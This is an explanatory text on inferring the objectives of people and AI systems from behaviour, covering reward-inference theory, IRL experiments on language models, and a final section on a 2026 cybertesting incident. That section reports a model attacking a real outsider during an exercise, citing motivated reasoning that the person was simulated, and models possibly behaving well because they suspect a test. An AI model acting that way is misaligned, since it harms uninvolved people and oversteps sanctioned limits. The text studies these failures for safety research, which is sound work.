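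## How far can the objectives of people and AI systems be inferred from what they do?

Every method so far assumes something about how the agent turns its reward into choices, even if only a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. The observer may not know even that limit when the agent is a person or a language model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred from behaviour when the reward and the agent's rationality are both unknown.

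### Four explanations for one price

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. The planner p maps R to a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π and the environment perfectly, so watching for longer would add no information.

Take the shop that charges $6 every day. These four pairs all fit, and the reward in the first is its true mean takings f:

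| Planner | Reward at $4, $6 and $8 | Best price under this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 3.60, 4.20, 3.20 | $6 |
| Choose the lowest reward | −3.60, −4.20, −3.20 | $8 |
| Charge $6 whatever the reward is | 0, 0, 0 | Any |
| Choose the highest reward | 0, 1, 0 | $6 |

The third planner produces the same behaviour whatever its reward, so we could replace the zeros with any other numbers. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

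An adviser in this position can only hedge. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, picking the wrong action can lose 2, while tossing a coin loses at most 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that no policy can keep its loss below half of the worst possible loss under every reward function.

Testing the agent in new environments distinguishes between rewards when the agent is known to be optimal, but it doesn't solve the problem here either. If demand changes and the shop moves to $8, the observer can reject the habit of always charging $6, but not the habit of charging $6 under the old demand and $8 under the new. No experiment can rule out the sign-flipped pair, because minimising −R is equivalent to maximising R in every environment.

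### Why simplicity doesn't decide

We would normally reject such explanations as contrived, because describing a habit that covers thousands of situations seems to require a long table, whereas "maximise takings" is short. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

By this measure, the long table can be short too. A program can work out the most profitable price in every situation, write down the results and call them a habit. The same trick works for any pair that fits. A few extra lines of code apply the planner to the reward, which gives π, and then attach π to a reward of zero. So

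K(habit π, zero reward) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c,

where K is the program length and c is the length of the extra lines. Similar code produces a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, as in the last row of the table. The sign-flipped pair needs only two minus signs.

For people, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer than these. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. An explanation that treats this influence as a bias has to specify what each person would have paid without it. That number isn't part of the person's behaviour, so it makes the program longer. The habit and the reward for following π don't need it. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation.

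Even a small constant c can matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. A difference of ten bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times as likely as another, and which one is shorter depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result fails in some languages, and they require one in which the basic operations are short. But choosing a language that makes maximisers much shorter to describe than minimisers amounts to assuming that agents usually pursue their rewards.

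### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Assuming partial rationality rules out the most dangerous alternative, −f. Suppose the shop is noisy but charges $6 more often than any other price. If we assume that it charges the best price most often, −f can't be its reward, because the best price under −f is $8. However, a reward for charging $6 in itself still fits. If we allow rewards of that kind, every bias counts as a preference, and the people in the experiment prefer to pay more when their social security number ends in high digits.

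Boltzmann-rationality is a stronger assumption, and it can mislead when mistakes are systematic. As Armstrong and Mindermann report, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman found that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. They instead model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and infer these together with the preferences. An observer could then explain why the gym-goer in the last section joins and never exercises. The observer has to choose which biases to model, and the method works if the person's actual bias is among them.

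Another approach is to learn the biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such method promising. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. But if it started with the mirror-image planner, which prefers low rewards, it could fit the same behaviour equally well and would infer the opposite reward. One can also train the planner on tasks with known rewards, but this requires someone to know those rewards and the person's biases to be the same in other tasks.

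People can judge each other's preferences, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that nobody wants their social security number to affect what they pay for chocolate. But when Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

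The result therefore rules out inferring rewards from behaviour alone, but it is a much weaker objection to inferring them from behaviour and modest assumptions together. One such assumption, that people usually do more good than harm to their own interests, is hardly controversial. The harder cases are those where reasonable people disagree about whether something is a mistake, and more data on the behaviour won't settle them.

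### Unknown beliefs

Even if the agent is perfectly rational, the observer may not know what it believes. Rawat and Rust explain that both econometrics and IRL infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs.

Suppose a driver chooses between a short road and a detour that takes 5 minutes longer. A jam on the short road adds 20 minutes. If the driver's reward falls by w for each minute on the road, and the driver believes that a jam has probability q, the detour's expected advantage is

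w(20q − 5).

A Boltzmann-rational driver with τ = 1 who takes the detour 73% of the time values it at 1 more than the other road. If the driver believes the probability of a jam, q, is 0.5, then the weight they put on saving time, w, is 0.2. But if q is 0.3, then w is 1, so the observer can't tell whether the driver expects many jams or is very impatient. If q is 0.25, the two roads take equally long on average, and the driver must like the detour for some other reason, perhaps its scenery.

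An experiment can separate some of these explanations by changing what the driver believes. If a reliable sign says that the short road is clear, the driver with w = 0.2 still takes the detour 27% of the time, while the driver with w = 1 takes it less than 1% of the time. The experiment works only if the driver reads the sign and believes it.

IRL can be useful without solving this problem. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published application, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved route quality by 16–24%. But if drivers avoid a road only because they wrongly expect jams, a model that assumes their beliefs are correct will infer that they dislike the road, the same mistake an observer makes by trusting a learner stuck on a decoy.

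### Predicting an AI system in a new situation

Developers often have a record of the rewards an AI system received, so its beliefs may be the main unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives what the system's past behaviour implies, in that case, about its decisions in a new environment.

They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected reward under that model. The observer sees the situations, decisions and rewards in the training environment, but not the model. They also assume grounding, which means that the model correctly predicts what happens in the training environment for every decision. This is plausible for a system that learned there by trial and error, but it does little to constrain what the model predicts in other environments.

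In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure level. Half of these patients recover with treatment 0, and all recover with treatment 1. After training, the AI will treat patients who also take a second drug, which brings their blood pressure to that level.

The training data show how often the 40% who were at this level anyway recover under each treatment, but not how often the other 60% do. The AI's model could predict that anywhere from none to all of that 60% will recover. Its predicted recovery rate is therefore between 20% and 80% for treatment 0, and between 40% and 100% for treatment 1. The predicted advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from 40 − 80 = −40 to 100 − 20 = 80 percentage points, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even with unlimited training data.

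When no other information about the patient is available, the observer can rule out decision d\* if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(recovers, Z = z) > P_d\*(recovers, Z = z) + 1 − P_d\*(Z = z).

Here Z is the variable that the new environment fixes at z, and the probabilities come from training. The left-hand side is the lowest value the AI could assign to d, and the right-hand side is the highest it could assign to d\*. If 70% of patients had the relevant blood pressure in training and the recovery rates were the same, treatment 1 would cure at least 70% of patients and treatment 0 at most 35 + 30 = 65%. The observer could then be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0.

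Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact, so if no decision meets it, the observer can't rule any of them out. Observing the AI in more environments can tighten the bounds. But if the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen.

Some of the AI's beliefs are hard to infer even in the training environment. One is the share of patients it expects to harm by choosing treatment 1, meaning those who would recover with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1. In the example, 40% of all patients recover with treatment 0, and 40% don't recover with treatment 1. These could be the same people or completely different ones, so the share the AI expects to harm could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Fairness can also be hard to infer. Under one definition, a decision is fair if a patient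 from another group would have done equally well, and Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can never rule out that the AI considers its decisions fair in this sense.

All these bounds assume that the AI maximises the recorded reward. It may instead have learned a different goal that correlated with high reward in training. If nothing is known about how that goal relates to the reward, the treatment's advantage could again be anything from −100 to 100 percentage points. If, for every combination of treatment and blood pressure, at least 90% of patients who recover by the recorded measure also count as healthy by the AI's own standard, the range is −64 to 82. The observer needs other evidence for the 90% figure, because the recorded rewards don't reveal the AI's standard.

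### Rewards fitted to language models

A developer who trains a language model with a known reward can test whether IRL recovers that reward. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning from Failures* with small models of 135 to 410 million parameters. They trained each model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then collected one response from the original model and one from the trained model for each of 20,000 prompts, and fitted a reward under which the trained model's response should score higher.

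Failure-aware IRL gives extra weight to pairs of responses that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It adds a correction to the reward for these pairs and requires a clearer difference between the two responses. One version also uses toxicity labels to find the errors, while the other uses only the scores.

The results below are for the model with 410 million parameters. The F1 score measures how well the fitted reward works as a toxicity classifier, with 1 being perfect. The distance between the fitted reward and the one used in training is a version of Skalse and Abate's in which exact opposites are 2 apart instead of 1.

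| Method | F1 score | Distance from the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL, max-margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Ordinary IRL, max-entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware with labels, max-margin | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware with labels, max-entropy | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware without labels, max-margin | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware without labels, max-entropy | 0.802 | 0.822 |

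The reward that classifies text best is further from the training reward than those recovered by either version of ordinary IRL. Patel and colleagues write that failure-aware IRL without labels achieves the smallest distance, but their table shows the opposite. A reward can thus get better at separating toxic from harmless text while getting worse at reproducing the scores that trained the model.

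They also prove that requiring larger margins shrinks the set of feasible rewards, and conclude that this reduces ambiguity. But the algorithm sets these margins, and they don't come from anything the language model did. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, a larger margin mostly restricts the reward's scale. Doubling a reward that separates every pair by at least 0.8 gives one that separates every pair by at least 1.6. A larger margin therefore excludes small rewards but keeps every ranking of responses that the smaller margin allowed.

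The method did not recover the original reward itself, but the fitted rewards still served much of its purpose. When Patel and colleagues used them to retrain a model, about 6% of its responses were toxic with the failure-aware reward and 9% with the ordinary one, compared with 4% with the original reward.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted a more structured reward to larger models. In the test, someone who has made a cake or written a poem asks what a speaker thought of it. The language model is given the speaker's opinion as a rating from one to five stars and chooses among eight phrases, such as "not amazing". A model from cognitive science represents each choice as a trade-off between being informative, being kind and appearing to care about both. The fitted weights show how much each goal counts.

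These weights shifted in the expected direction when the prompt asked for honesty or kindness. This shift is some evidence that the weights measure what their names suggest, because the experimenters knew which goal they had changed. On choices held out from the fit, the mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights. This error measures how well the estimated weights predict choices, but their accuracy could not be checked directly because there were no true weights to compare them with.

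Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights while training eight smaller models, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback and two training methods. Most of the change in the weights happened in the first quarter of training. The starting model had a larger lasting effect on them than the feedback data or the training method. The fitted weights therefore describe a model's overall tendencies, including those it had before this training, and can't be read as the reward that the training used.

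### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was running cybersecurity exercises with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In one run, the model tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

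The model had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. The original transcript doesn't settle whether it attacked because it mistook a real person for a simulated one or because it was prepared to attack a real person to complete its task, since the first explanation concerns the model's beliefs and the second its objectives. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces an attempt to find out, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments.

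They went back to the point just before the attack and condensed the run into the kind of summary that models use to continue long tasks. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue from each edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

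After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking, including in every observed run with all 16 edits. Missing information therefore can't explain the attacks, since the model had enough to answer correctly. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.) A direct prohibition affected the model's behaviour far more than evidence of harm did.

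The same gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models compared, but it depended partly on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

It is unclear what the model "believed" while it was attacking. It may have been able to draw the right conclusion but done so only when someone asked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

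Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human using such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors or a general lack of ability would not produce that pattern. The researchers suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they had no access to the training details and call their evidence indirect.

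Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the full attack in 60% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If these reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack in an easier scenario and Opus 5.5 would not, so equal attack rates don't imply equal objectives. But the reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which the researchers could not verify.

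The experiments also couldn't rule out awareness of being tested as an explanation. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked much less. They may have better objectives, or they may behave well because they suspect a test. Both explanations predict low attack rates in these scenarios, so separating them would require scenarios that the models don't recognise as alignment tests.

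Suspecting a simulation can distort the results in the other direction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the full attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Models can also be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was when it said that a real person was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model says that nothing is real.
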